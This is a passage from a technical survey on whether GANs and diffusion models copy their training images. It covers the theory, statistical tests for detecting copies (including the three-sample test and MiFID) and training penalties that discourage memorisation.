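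Invertibility means that the distorted distributions match only if the undistorted ones do, so the generator that matches the distorted training set is still the one that copies the training images. Adding Gaussian noise to both real and generated images also leaves the minimum at $P_n$, but adding it only to the training images moves the minimum to a smoothed version of $P_n$.

The same is true of adaptive pseudo augmentation, a later method from *Deceive D* (2021), which mixes some generated images into the real ones to make the critic less confident. If a share $\alpha$ of the "real" images are generated, every critic's gap is multiplied by $1-\alpha$, so the copier's distance is still 0.

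The FID scores do not show whether the better generators copied their training data. Karras and colleagues computed the FID of a simulated generator that replays its training set. With 1,000 faces, their augmented GAN reached the same score, and they concluded that FID could no longer be used to distinguish them.

Critic overfitting remains a central concern when data is scarce, and the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents adaptive augmentation as a way to prevent it. More data also helps. The BigGAN paper, as quoted in the forum post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, reports that training tended to collapse on ImageNet without heavy regularisation but stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset.

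### Generators whose outputs miss the training images

If a generator copied its training images, it would produce each of them from some latent vector. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, searched for such vectors in several strong GANs, including StyleGAN-XL, BigGAN and a StyleGAN2 trained with adaptive augmentation on about 5,000 animal photographs. For a given image $x$, they used gradient descent to find the $z$ that minimises $\|G(z)-x\|$. They started each search from the latent vector of the closest of about 500 generated images, and repeated the search about four times.

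The search found $x$ almost exactly when $x$ was itself an output of the GAN. For training images, the best match was usually a realistic picture of something else, such as a different bird in a similar setting, and the error was about ten times as large. Most of the training images were not among the generator's possible outputs.

That is good evidence against exact copying in these GANs, but the search might have missed training images that the generator can make. Its success on generated images does not show that gradient descent can find every image in the generator's range. Friedman and Weiss also searched only the space of the original latent vectors. This is the right space for the question, because sampling starts there, but it is harder to search than the intermediate spaces in StyleGAN networks.

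A perfect generator would come close to the training images. In the running example, $G(z)=z$ can output all four training points, but it isn't copying them, because it produces them no more often than any other number. If real photographs lie on a thin sheet in the space of images, a perfect generator's outputs cover that sheet and come arbitrarily close to every training image. Missing the training images therefore suggests that these GANs are some way from $P^*$ as well as from $P_n$.

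Other results support this. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on pictures of blue herons reconstructed sports cars about as well as herons, and some images of house numbers better than it did herons. Friedman and Weiss also added a little noise to the outputs to give each GAN a density, then estimated the log-likelihood of unseen images. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL scored −7.27 bits per dimension, worse than a diffusion model's −2.99, although its FID was better (1.88 against 2.92).

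### The same minimum in diffusion models

Researchers have measured how models approach copying in much more detail for diffusion models. These are trained by adding noise to the training images and having a network predict the noise. This amounts to learning the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. The score of $P_n$ blurred by the noise minimises the loss exactly, and a model that used it would generate only training images.

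*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proved that the true score has a higher training loss than this copying score, just as the perfect generator in a GAN has a higher loss than the copier. For well-separated mixtures in high dimensions, the gap stays large even when the number of examples grows as any polynomial in the dimension. The paper also proved that a network has to grow with the dataset to approximate the copying score, while a compact one is enough for the true score. For GANs, Arora, Risteski and Zhang showed the weaker result that a generator with enough weights to store the images *can* replay them.

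In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of celebrities, each 32×32 pixels. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images $n$. Copying began after about $300n$ steps, which is around 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and would be around 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between the two times gives good images and no copies.

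With batches of 512, the model has used each training image about 150,000 times before copying begins. Bonnaire and colleagues also tried using the whole dataset at every step, so that all models had used each image equally often. Copying still began later for larger datasets, so repetition does not explain the delay. Their explanation is that networks learn broad patterns first, as with the waves in the running example, and the broad part of the copying score is close to the true score. The part that depends on the particular training images is fine-grained and takes a long time to learn.

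This proportional delay is a finding about diffusion models. For GANs, the evidence on timing is Yang and E's theorem, whose model has no generator network, and the seven-point experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues. The drift in Yang and E's bound reaches a given size after a time of order $\sqrt n$, while Bonnaire and colleagues measured a delay proportional to $n$. These rates need not agree, since one comes from a bound on a simplified model and the other is a measurement. A GAN may also never start copying, because its critic can fail first, as it did in the experiments of Karras and colleagues. A diffusion model has no critic, and its loss has a fixed target, so longer training tends to bring it closer to the copying score.

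GANs and diffusion models both copy less as the dataset grows. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found strong replication in diffusion models trained on small datasets. It noted that earlier studies of GANs had found none, though Feng and colleagues had by then reported some. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) measured the decline for diffusion models on four image datasets and found that wider networks keep copying at larger dataset sizes. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that wider networks reach both stages sooner, in proportion to their width, so a wide network would copy more than a narrow one after the same number of training steps.

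Pham found a third kind of output, which the model produces repeatedly although it resembles no training image. These "spurious" samples are most common at dataset sizes where the model shifts from copying to generating new images. They are similar to the repeated faces from DCGAN in 2017, which did not match the training set either.

A model can stop copying before it has learned what matters in the data. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, analysed this exactly for linear models, which multiply a Gaussian latent vector by a matrix estimated from the data. Such a model makes a sample in one pass, like a GAN's generator, but has no critic. With one training example it copies perfectly. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the overlap between an output and its closest training example falls roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$,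 so the model has almost stopped copying after a few thousand examples, whatever the dimension.

Two such models trained on separate datasets then begin to produce the same output from the same latent vector once $n$ is comparable to the dimension $d$. Maillard and Goldt show that the models can agree almost completely without having found the main direction in which the data vary, although researchers had taken the same agreement between diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces as a sign of generalisation. If the variance is $1+\beta$ in the main direction and 1 in all others, the model starts to find that direction only when $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. For $\beta=0.1$ that is 100 examples per dimension, far more than it takes for the copying to stop.

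## Testing whether generated samples are new

A larger training set makes copying less likely, but it does not show whether a particular generator copies. Nor does a small distance to held-out data, because a copier can achieve that too. A more direct test compares the generator's samples with fresh examples from $P^*$, which come close to training examples only by chance:

1. Before training, set aside some of the data and keep it away from both networks.
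2. Choose a distance under which a copy lies close to its original.
3. Find the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example, and do the same for each held-out example.
4. Compare the two sets of distances. If the generated samples lie closer, the generator may be copying.
5. Look at which training examples the closest samples resemble, because a generator can copy a few examples heavily without changing the overall comparison much.

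### Setting data aside

The held-out examples stand in for fresh draws from $P^*$, so they must be independent of the training set. For example, the breast cancer dataset that Karras and colleagues used has 1,944 crops from 162 images. If we split the crops at random, most held-out crops will share an image with some training crop and probably look much like it. The baseline distances will then be too small, so a generator that reproduces training crops may look normal. Splitting by image, or better by patient, avoids this.

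Duplicates have the same effect. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) reports that commonly used datasets contain many near duplicates. It is best to remove these before splitting the data.

A baseline from a different source causes the opposite error. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reports that samples from a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10 lay closer to the training images than CIFAR-10.1 images did. But other researchers assembled CIFAR-10.1 later to resemble the original, and classifiers do worse on it than on the original test set, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the two collections.

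### Choosing a distance

Two photographs that look alike to a person can have very different pixel values. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019), Webster, Rabin and colleagues found that the nearest training image by pixel distance often matched a face's pose, but that flipping the image was enough to break the match. A generator that mirrored its training photographs could therefore pass a pixel-based test for copying.

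Most tests instead compare the features that a pretrained classifier computes from each image, and the choice of classifier affects the results. *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a competition in which 924 teams made 11,192 submissions of generated dog pictures, using 20,579 training photographs. The organisers used features from Inception for the public ranking and from NASNet for the final one. NASNet more clearly separated honest entries from those that copied on purpose. Among the 500 best honest entries, changing the classifier moved an entry's FID rank by 95 places on average, and only one entry was in the top five under both classifiers.

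Inception was trained to classify ImageNet images, so its features may differ systematically between photographs in the ImageNet training set and held-out ones. Features from a network trained on other data avoid this problem.

The choice of distance also determines what counts as a copy. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* gives the example of a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images. Its outputs are far from the originals in pixel space, so a pixel-based test would miss the copying. A test using features that ignore colour would detect it, but if the features ignore too much, the test could treat images of two different dogs in the same pose as copies.

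### Nearest-neighbour panels

Papers on GANs often print a few generated images next to their nearest training images. Even if every pair differs, the generator may still copy, because a small panel can easily miss copies. If 1% of outputs are copies, 20 random samples have an 82% chance of containing none. It takes about 3,000 samples without a single copy to show, with 95% confidence, that copies make up less than one output in a thousand.

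A close match between a generated image and a training image does not prove copying. A second panel that pairs held-out images with their nearest training images would show how close a match to expect by chance.

### Inception score, FID and the neural divergence

A model that copies its training images scores better than a real GAN on both of the scores that practitioners usually report. The Inception score is the exponential of the average KL divergence between a classifier's label probabilities for each generated image and the average of those probabilities over all generated images. It is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. It does not compare the generated images with the training images, so it cannot detect copying.

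FID fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images. With means $\mu_r,\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r,\Sigma_g$, it equals

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A large training set has nearly the same mean and covariance as $P^*$, so a copier gets a low FID even against held-out images.

In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) used CIFAR-10 to compare a Wasserstein GAN with a model that copies the training set. They also tried a neural divergence, for which they trained a critic from scratch with the gradient-penalty loss to separate generated images from real ones. The critic's final objective was the score.

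| Score | GAN | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Inception score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID to training images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID to test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural divergence to training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| Neural divergence to test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Only the neural divergence to held-out images ranks the GAN above the copier. The critic that computes this divergence is trained on 25 million generated images. A copier of CIFAR-10 can produce only 50,000 different images, so the critic can learn to recognise each one.

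A score that needs only a small sample cannot show whether generated samples are new. Gulrajani and colleagues show that if $m$ samples are enough to estimate a distance accurately, a model that has memorised about $m^2$ examples from a distribution scores almost as well as the distribution itself, because $m$ draws rarely repeat an example. For a model that has memorised a training set of 50,000 images, this applies to any distance that can be estimated accurately from about 224 samples.

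"Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization" counts how many training images a copier must memorise to score better than a GAN trained on 32×32 ImageNet pictures. The copier needed 32 images under the Inception score, 1,024 under FID, 32,768 under the neural network divergence with a small critic, and more than a million with the standard critic.

On CIFAR-10, the neural divergence gave two models without a critic, an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, scores of 16.17 and 18.11, worse than the copier's. A worse score than the copier's therefore does not show that a model copies. The GAN may have done better partly because it trained on a similar loss. A better score than the copier's does not rule out copying either, since a generator that was perfect except for copying 1% of the time would easily get one.

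Adding noise to memorised images can also make the score misleadingly good. In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) memorised 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set and added heavy random noise each time they output one. The noisy digits were still recognisable, yet they scored much better than all 60,000 clean digits. Because the noise makes every output different, the critic cannot learn to recognise particular images. They propose generating 60,000 noisy images once and training the critic on that fixed set, so that noise worsens the score instead of improving it. But a perfect generator then also supplies only 60,000 different images, so the score is probably less able to distinguish it from a generator that copies the whole training set.

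### A penalty for copying in the competition score

The organisers of the dog competition expected cheating and added a penalty for copying to FID. Let $s$ be the average cosine distance, in feature space, from a generated image to its nearest training image. The memorisation-informed FID is

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{FID}/s & \text{if } s<\tau,\\ \mathrm{FID} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

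apart from a tiny constant added to $s$ to avoid division by zero. The organisers chose the threshold $\tau$ after the competition closed, at the value that best separated honest entries from copied ones.

Some entrants submitted altered training images, and others trained a GAN to copy the training images. To build these "memorisation GANs", entrants first trained the critic on the training images alone, so that it learned which images were in the training set. They then froze the critic and trained the generator against it, giving the generator a separate input for each training image. These entries reached top-tier scores before the organisers banned them.

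The penalty applied to most copiers but not all, and also to some honest entries. The organisers had to read the code of the top 1,000 submissions. Because $s$ is an average, a generator that copies only some of the time can avoid the penalty. Suppose honest entries have $s=0.4$ and $\tau=0.2$. A generator that copies 40% of the time and is otherwise honest has $s=0.24$ and is not penalised. Entrants could also distort copies slightly to raise $s$.

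Among the 500 best honest entries, the correlation between FID and $s$ was above 0.95, so entries with better FID lay closer to the training images. This is weaker evidence of widespread unintentional copying than Bai and colleagues suggest, because any generator that improves moves closer to the training set until its samples are as close as fresh draws from the data distribution. The competition's measure had no held-out baseline, so it could not show whether the entries were closer than that.

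*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) uses held-out images to compute a single score for a generator. It places a Gaussian around each generated sample in feature space and makes the Gaussian very narrow if the sample overfits. The score is poor if the mixture of these Gaussians gives held-out images a low likelihood. The staircase generator in the running example would get four very narrow Gaussians, and almost every held-out point would fall between them.

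### The three-sample test

The test that Meehan and colleagues proposed follows the procedure above most closely. It uses the training set, $n$ held-out examples and $m$ generated ones:

1. Compute the distance from each held-out and each generated example to its nearest training example.
2. Compare every generated example with every held-out one, and let $U$ be the number of pairs in which the generated example is farther from the training set.
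3. If the generator is perfect, $U$ is about half of the $mn$ pairs. Compute
$$Z=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}.$$

A strongly negative $Z$ means the generated samples are too close to the training set, and a strongly positive one means they are too far away. With 1,000 examples of each kind, $U$ has mean 500,000 and standard deviation about 12,900, so $Z=-3$ means the generated example is farther away in only 46% of pairs.

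A generator may copy in one region and miss the data in another, and the two effects can cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by clustering the training set, compute $Z$ in each cell, and average the results. The effects can still cancel in the average, so the values for individual cells are worth checking too.

The method was tested on models that place a Gaussian of adjustable width on each training point. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, FID hardly changed as the Gaussians shrank below the best width, while the test statistic fell sharply. On handwritten digits, the statistic was somewhat negative even at the best width, so a mildly negative value does not prove copying.

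An older test by Lopez-Paz and Oquab pools generated and training examples and measures how often an example's nearest neighbour comes from the same set. A model that copies its training data should score close to zero. But the test needs equal numbers of generated and training examples, so Meehan and colleagues used only 10,000 training digits to match their 10,000 generated ones. Most copied digits then had no original in the pool, and the models that copied most got the best scores.

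They also applied their test to three ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN. The statistic stayed well below zero unless they let BigGAN use nearly its full range of latent vectors. But with only 50 held-out images per class, they could use just three cells. The copied cells they illustrate have $Z$ values of −1.46 and −1.00, which chance could easily produce.

A generator can also lie too close to the training set without copying. In the high-dimensional Gaussian that Arora and colleagues used, two independent draws are about 1.41 apart, but a generator that always outputs the mean is only about 1 away from each training point. It therefore gets an extremely negative $Z$ although it copies no training point. BigGAN's outputs become more typical and less varied when it uses a narrower range of latent vectors, so this effect may explain part of its result. The effect is an example of the objection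 that Majhi and Bagchi raised.

### A worked example with 1,000 samples of each kind

Suppose we have 1,000 generated images and 1,000 held-out ones. We choose a radius before looking at the results, and find that 50 held-out images lie within that radius of a training image. How many generated images must lie that close before copying becomes the likely explanation?

If $h$ held-out and $k$ generated images fall within the radius, the standard comparison of two proportions is

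$$Z=\frac{(k-h)/1000}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\cdot 2/1000}},\qquad \hat p=\frac{h+k}{2000}.$$

The table's threshold is $Z=3$, which a perfect generator reaches about once in 740 tests. The values in the last column hold if all copies fall within the radius and the other outputs behave like fresh draws.

| Held-out images within the radius | Generated images needed | Excess | Share of outputs that are copies |
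|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 19 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 84 | 34 | 3.6% |
| 200 | 257 | 57 | 7.1% |

The probability that a generator with an excess of close images is copying also depends on how common copying is among generators. Suppose one generator in ten copies, and copies make up 3.6% of its outputs. With a baseline of 50, flagging every generator that has 68 or more close images catches 92% of those that copy. It also flags 5% of the others, so about a third of the flagged generators do not copy, and an excess of 18 is only weak evidence against chance. Raising the threshold to 84 catches only half of those that copy, but an excess of 34 is strong evidence, because only about one flagged generator in 40 does not copy.

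A smaller radius makes the test more sensitive, as long as the copies still fall inside it. If no held-out images lie within the radius, ten generated images inside it are enough to indicate copying, because all ten would come from the generated group by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

Suppose a generator reproduces three patients' scans, each in 0.5% of its outputs. Of 1,000 samples, about 15 are copies. If the rest behave like fresh draws, about 64 samples fall within the radius, which is below both thresholds. If the rest are slightly blurred and only 3% of them fall within the radius, the total is about 45, which is below the baseline. The generator passes the test in both cases, despite the copies.

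Counting the matches for each training image reveals the copying. Each of the three scans has about five matches, while the 50 held-out matches should be spread over many training images. Some typical images lie near many others, so each scan's count should be compared with the largest number of held-out images that match any one training image. Drawing more samples also helps and requires no more data. A million outputs would contain about 5,000 copies of each scan.

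### Finding the copied examples

*Data-Copying in Generative Models* turns this idea into a definition. An output $x'$ copies a training example $x$ if some ball $B$ centred on $x$ contains $x'$ and satisfies

$$P_G(B)\ge\lambda P^*(B)\quad\text{and}\quad P^*(B)\le\gamma .$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets how over-represented the region must be, and $\gamma$, which keeps the region small. The copy rate is the share of outputs that copy some training example. It is 0 for a perfect generator, and 1 for a copier if $P^*$ has a density.

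In the running example, a very small ball around 1/8 contains a quarter of the staircase's outputs but almost none of the probability of $P^*$, so the staircase meets the definition for every $\lambda$. The generator that adds noise of up to 1/64 to a random training point puts eight times as much probability near each point as $P^*$ does, so it counts as copying if $\lambda$ is 5 but not if $\lambda$ is 20.

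To estimate the copy rate, the method draws many outputs and finds the largest ball around each training example that meets the definition. It then draws fresh outputs and counts how many fall in these balls. $P^*(B)$ is hard to estimate because such small balls contain hardly any data, so the method counts training examples in a larger ball and scales down. If the data have $k$ intrinsic dimensions, halving the radius divides the probability by about $2^k$. This requires no held-out data, but it assumes that $P^*$ is smooth at small scales. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* proves that without some assumption of this kind, a detector may need arbitrarily many training examples. Its guarantee also requires the number of generated samples to grow at least as fast as the square of the training set size, which would mean billions of samples for 50,000 images.

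Its experiment used 2,000 training points in two crescent shapes. In some of its outputs, the generator copied one of 20 training points with a little noise. It drew the rest from a blurred version of the crescents. The new method detected copying at every rate tried, from 10% to 40% of outputs. The three-sample test never detected it with a single cell. With 5 or 10 cells it detected copying only at 40%, and with 20 cells only at 30% and 40%. These misses show the masking effect from the worked example, which the experiment was designed to produce.

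Two newer rules classify each output separately. Bonnaire and colleagues' rule of one third compares an output's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images, while Majhi and Bagchi's threshold depends on the typical spacing of real images. The rule of one third avoids the problem with the generator that always outputs the mean, because the mean is about equally far from all training images.

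Both rules still need a baseline, which is the fraction of fresh draws from $P^*$ that they count as copies. For the rule of one third, this is five-eighths in the running example, but it is usually close to zero in high dimensions. The rule of one third also misses copies of any image that appears twice in the training set, because the nearest and second-nearest training images are then equally close.

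### Searching the generator for training images

If the generator is available, we can look for training images directly by searching for latent vectors that reproduce them. Webster and colleagues ran this search on both training and held-out images, and Friedman and Weiss later used the same kind of search. If the generator has memorised its training images, the search should recover them more accurately than the held-out ones.

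They summarised each set by its median squared error and computed the relative gap between the two medians. They tested whether the errors differed with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two cumulative distributions where they differ most. The table gives some of their results on celebrity faces. GLO is a generator trained without a critic to reproduce each training image from a fixed latent vector.

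| Model | Training images | Gap in median error | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 76% | below $10^{-6}$ |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | below $10^{-6}$ |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |

The test detected memorisation in GLO with small training sets but not in the GANs, which did not train well on so few images. These GANs are from 2019 or earlier. In 2026, Majhi and Bagchi also found no copies among the samples from their small GANs.

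The search can fail even when the generator can produce the image. It found close matches for 67% of one GAN's outputs on the first attempt and 96% after ten restarts. For a progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, it recovered none of the outputs exactly, so the test would have been meaningless. Anyone using this method should therefore first check that it recovers generated images.

The test can also miss rare copying. With 1,000 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 1% level detects a difference only if the two distributions differ by about 0.07 or more, so a generator that has memorised one training image in fifty will usually pass. The test also compares whole photographs, so it can miss other information that a generator reveals about its training set. Webster and colleagues noticed that a GAN trained on pictures of towers produced recognisable Eiffel Towers, which reveals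 something about the training set even if no single photograph reappears.

Another test that uses the generator requires no search. Thanh-Tung and Tran move between two latent vectors at constant speed and record the maximum speed at which the output changes. In the running example, the perfect generator's output changes at a constant speed, whereas the staircase's output stays still and then jumps. Their score adds the average maximum speed to a distance from the training data. High speed only suggests copying, because a good generator must also move quickly between groups of real data that have nothing in between.

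### Retraining without an example

The most direct way to find out whether a model depends on a particular example is to train it again without that example. The leave-one-out score of van den Burg and Williams is

$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid D)-\log P(x_i\mid D\setminus x_i),$$

where $D$ is the training set and $P$ is the model's density, averaged over random training runs. A score of 10 means that including $x_i$ in the training set makes it about 22,000 times more likely under the model.

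Retraining once for every example takes too much computation. "On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models" instead split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this ten times, for 100 training runs. It applied the method to variational autoencoders, for which the density could be estimated. The images with the highest memorisation scores often looked ordinary. Lowering the learning rate closed the gap between training and test loss but left some high scores, so a small gap did not rule out memorisation of particular images. The score was also only weakly related to a nearest-neighbour measure.

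This is partly because the score measures how much the learning procedure depends on an example, not whether the outputs are new. Suppose a model spreads each training point's probability evenly over an interval of width 1/4 around it. In the running example, the model reproduces $P^*$ exactly, so none of its outputs count as copies. But if we remove the training point at 1/8, the density there drops to 0, so the score is infinite.

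A GAN has no density, so the score does not apply to it directly. One could instead train generators with and without each image and count how many of their outputs fall near it. Ten training runs would be enough, each leaving out a different tenth of the images. If a generator only copied its 50,000 training images, each equally often, a million samples would contain about 20 copies of each training image and almost none of an image that was left out.

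## Changing the training so that copying is penalised

Tests can detect copying only after training. Another approach is to change the training so that copying no longer gives the lowest loss. Vardanyan and colleagues give the most complete theory of this approach. They add a penalty to the Wasserstein GAN and prove a lower bound on the distance between the trained generator and the training set.

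### A penalty that makes the generator invertible

A copier sends many latent vectors to the same image. The staircase, for example, sends a whole quarter of the interval to 1/8, so the output does not reveal which latent vector produced it. Vardanyan and colleagues penalise this loss of information. They add a third network $h$, which takes an image and returns a latent vector, and train the generator to minimise

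$$W_1(P_G,P_n)+\lambda\,\min_h\ \mathbb E_z\big[\|h(G(z))-z\|^2\big].$$

The latent vectors are uniform on the cube $[0,1]^d$, and $h$ ranges over functions that are $L$-Lipschitz for some fixed $L$. If the second term is zero, $h$ is a left inverse of $G$, meaning that it recovers each latent vector exactly from its image. Such a generator never sends two latent vectors to the same image, so it produces any particular image, including any training image, with probability 0.

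Ruling out near copies requires the limit on the slope of $h$. A generator that spreads its outputs evenly over intervals of width $w$ around the four training points of the running example has a left inverse, but the slope of that inverse is $1/(4w)$. At $w=1/100$, every output lies within $1/200$ of a training point and the slope is 25.

Vardanyan and colleagues train the critic as usual, with a gradient penalty and five critic steps for each generator step. They then update the generator and $h$ together to raise the critic's score and reduce the error in recovering $z$. An autoencoder uses a similar pair of networks in the opposite order, turning an image into a latent vector and back, so its training rewards it for reproducing the training images.

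### How far the outputs must stay from the training set

The proof turns the slope limit on $h$ into a limit on how many outputs can lie near a training image.

1. Suppose that $h(G(z))=z$ for every $z$ and that $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz. Choose a training image $x_i$ and a radius $r$.
2. If $G(z)$ lies within $r$ of $x_i$, then $\|z-h(x_i)\|=\|h(G(z))-h(x_i)\|\le Lr$. The latent vector therefore lies in a ball of radius $Lr$ around $h(x_i)$.
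3. That ball has volume $V_d(Lr)^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. Since $z$ is uniform on a cube of volume 1, the chance of landing within $r$ of $x_i$ is at most $V_d(Lr)^d$.
4. The chance of landing within $r$ of any of the $n$ training images is at most $nV_d(Lr)^d$. This equals 1/2 when $r=1/\big(L(2V_dn)^{1/d}\big)$, so at least half of the outputs are at least that far from every training image.
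5. Moving $P_G$ onto the training images means carrying that half a distance of at least $r$, so W1 is at least $r/2$.

The published bound is slightly smaller because the proof caps distances at 1. For every distribution $Q$ that produces only training images,

$$W_1(P_G,Q)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2L\big(1+(2V_dn)^{1/d}\big)}.$$

The bound holds for any weights in $Q$, so it also applies to the distance to a generator that repeats a few training images.

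With $L=1$, $d=1$ and $n=4$, the bound is 1/34. The perfect generator in the running example has $h(x)=x$, which is 1-Lipschitz, and its true distance from $P_n$ is 1/16. Most of the difference comes from step 4, which considers only one radius. Adding up the contributions of all radii gives the stronger bound

$$\frac{d}{d+1}\cdot\frac{1}{L(V_dn)^{1/d}},$$

which is exactly 1/16 here. With ten latent dimensions and 50,000 training images, the published bound is about 0.11 and the stronger one is 0.28.

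For someone worried about a single patient's scan, step 3 is more useful than the bound on W1. With $d=10$ and $L=2$, at most 2.6 outputs in ten million can lie within 0.1 of any given scan. But the limit grows with the tenth power of $L$, so it rises to one output in 3,700 with $L=4$, and with $L=10$ it exceeds 1 and gives no protection.

### Why the penalty need not reduce accuracy

Suppose that $P^*$ is itself the distribution of $G^*(z)$ for some generator $G^*$ that has an $L$-Lipschitz left inverse. The penalty for $G^*$ is then zero, whatever the weight $\lambda$. Because the trained generator minimises the whole loss, its loss is no higher than that of $G^*$, and therefore

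$$W_1(P_G,P_n)\le W_1(P^*,P_n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad W_1(P_G,P^*)\le 2\,W_1(P^*,P_n).$$

The error is at most twice the copier's, and this bound does not depend on $\lambda$. For $d>2$ both errors are of order $n^{-1/d}$, which is the minimax rate for Lipschitz generators and does not depend on the number of pixels.

If $P^*$ has no such generator, the bound gains a term that grows with $\lambda$. This can happen with ordinary data, such as photographs of a vase turned through a full circle, with one latent number for the angle. The latent numbers 0 and 1 should give the same photograph, but an $L$-Lipschitz left inverse requires the two outputs to be at least $1/L$ apart. Step 3 also limits how much probability the generator can put near any image, including images that are common in the real data. If one tenth of the real data is the same picture, a generator that satisfies the constraint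 cannot reproduce that share. Vardanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when the true distribution has low diversity.

### How large the weight must be

With a finite $\lambda$, the generator can incur some penalty to get closer to $P_n$. If $h$ must be 1-Lipschitz, we can calculate the best generator in the running example exactly.

If the generator starts out perfect, with $h(x)=x$, then moving an output a distance $a$ towards its nearest training point reduces W1 by $a$ times that output's share of the probability, and raises the penalty term by $\lambda a^2$ times the same share. The best choice is $a=1/(2\lambda)$, or the whole distance to the training point if that is shorter, so every output that began within $1/(2\lambda)$ of a training point becomes an exact copy of it. No generator has a lower loss than the one that results from these moves, although a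 continuous generator can only approximate it, with steep ramps.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Outputs that are exact copies | $W_1(P_G,P_n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.016 |
| 40 | 10% | 0.051 |
| 400 | 1% | 0.061 |
| infinite (exact left inverse) | 0% | 0.0625 |

For general data, Vardanyan and colleagues subtract a correction from their bound to allow for the imperfect inverse. The bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ as the dataset grows, while the correction is of order $\sqrt{n^{-1/d}/\lambda}$, so the weight $\lambda$ must be of order $n^{1/d}$ to keep the correction smaller than the bound.

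The constants are large. In the running example, the corollary requires $\lambda\ge1{,}028$ and guarantees an average distance of at least 1/68. At that weight about one output in 257 is still an exact copy, because a bound on the average allows rare copying. With ten latent dimensions, 50,000 images and $L=1$, the required weight is at least 230. These conditions are sufficient but probably far from necessary.

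### What the experiments found

Vardanyan and colleagues tried penalty weights $\lambda$ of 0, 1, 4 and 8 on three datasets, which were 1,000 points from a noisy spiral in the plane (the "Swiss roll"), handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The penalty did not reduce image quality. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score was almost the same for all four weights, and the recovery error was smallest at $\lambda=8$. On the spiral, training was unstable with or without the penalty.

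They saw no gain in novelty, because the GANs did not seem to copy even at $\lambda=0$. Similarly, Majhi and Bagchi trained a GAN on only 50 images and found that 83.6% of its samples lay nearer to a training image than to a held-out one, but none was a near copy by their threshold. A test of whether the penalty prevents copying would have to use settings where ordinary GANs do copy, such as the small datasets on which Feng and colleagues saw BigGAN and StyleGAN2 replicate photographs.

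The training procedure also puts no limit on the slope of $h$, so $L$ is unknown and a small recovery error does not rule out near copies. For the spiral, with two latent dimensions, the corollary would require a weight of at least about 4,800 if $L=1$, but the experiment used 8.

Even if $L$ were known, the bound would not guarantee new photographs, because it measures distance in pixel values. In Arora, Risteski and Zhang's construction, the generator writes its latent vector into a few pixels of a stored image. Suppose a generator stores a training set of 32×32 colour images, picks one according to the region in which $z$ falls, and overwrites 30 of its 3,072 pixel values with $z$. The function that reads those 30 values is a 1-Lipschitz left inverse, so the generator incurs no penalty. Each output is roughly 2 away from its original, which satisfies the lower bound, but anyone would recognise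 it as the same photograph with a few speckles.

### Rejecting outputs that are too close

In 2022, Bai and colleagues proposed memorisation rejection, which changes only the generator's step:

1. Train the critic as usual, on all outputs.
2. Draw latent vectors for the generator's step, and find each output's distance to its nearest training image in the feature space of the Inception classifier.
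3. Discard any output closer than a threshold $\tau$, and keep drawing until the batch is full.
4. Update the generator on the outputs that remain.

There is no rejection once training ends, so users get everything the generator produces.

Bai and colleagues trained three GANs on CIFAR-10 and measured copying with the three-sample test of Meehan and colleagues. For BigGAN, raising $\tau$ to 0.13 reduced copying with almost no change in FID. Higher thresholds reduced copying further but made the FID worse, and at 0.16 the test still showed slight copying. The method worked best on the classes that the GAN copied most, and hardly affected the others. The gains also appeared when they measured distances with other classifiers, so the generator was not just exploiting quirks of Inception's features. Training took up to twice as long, because every generator step needs features and a nearest-neighbour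 search.

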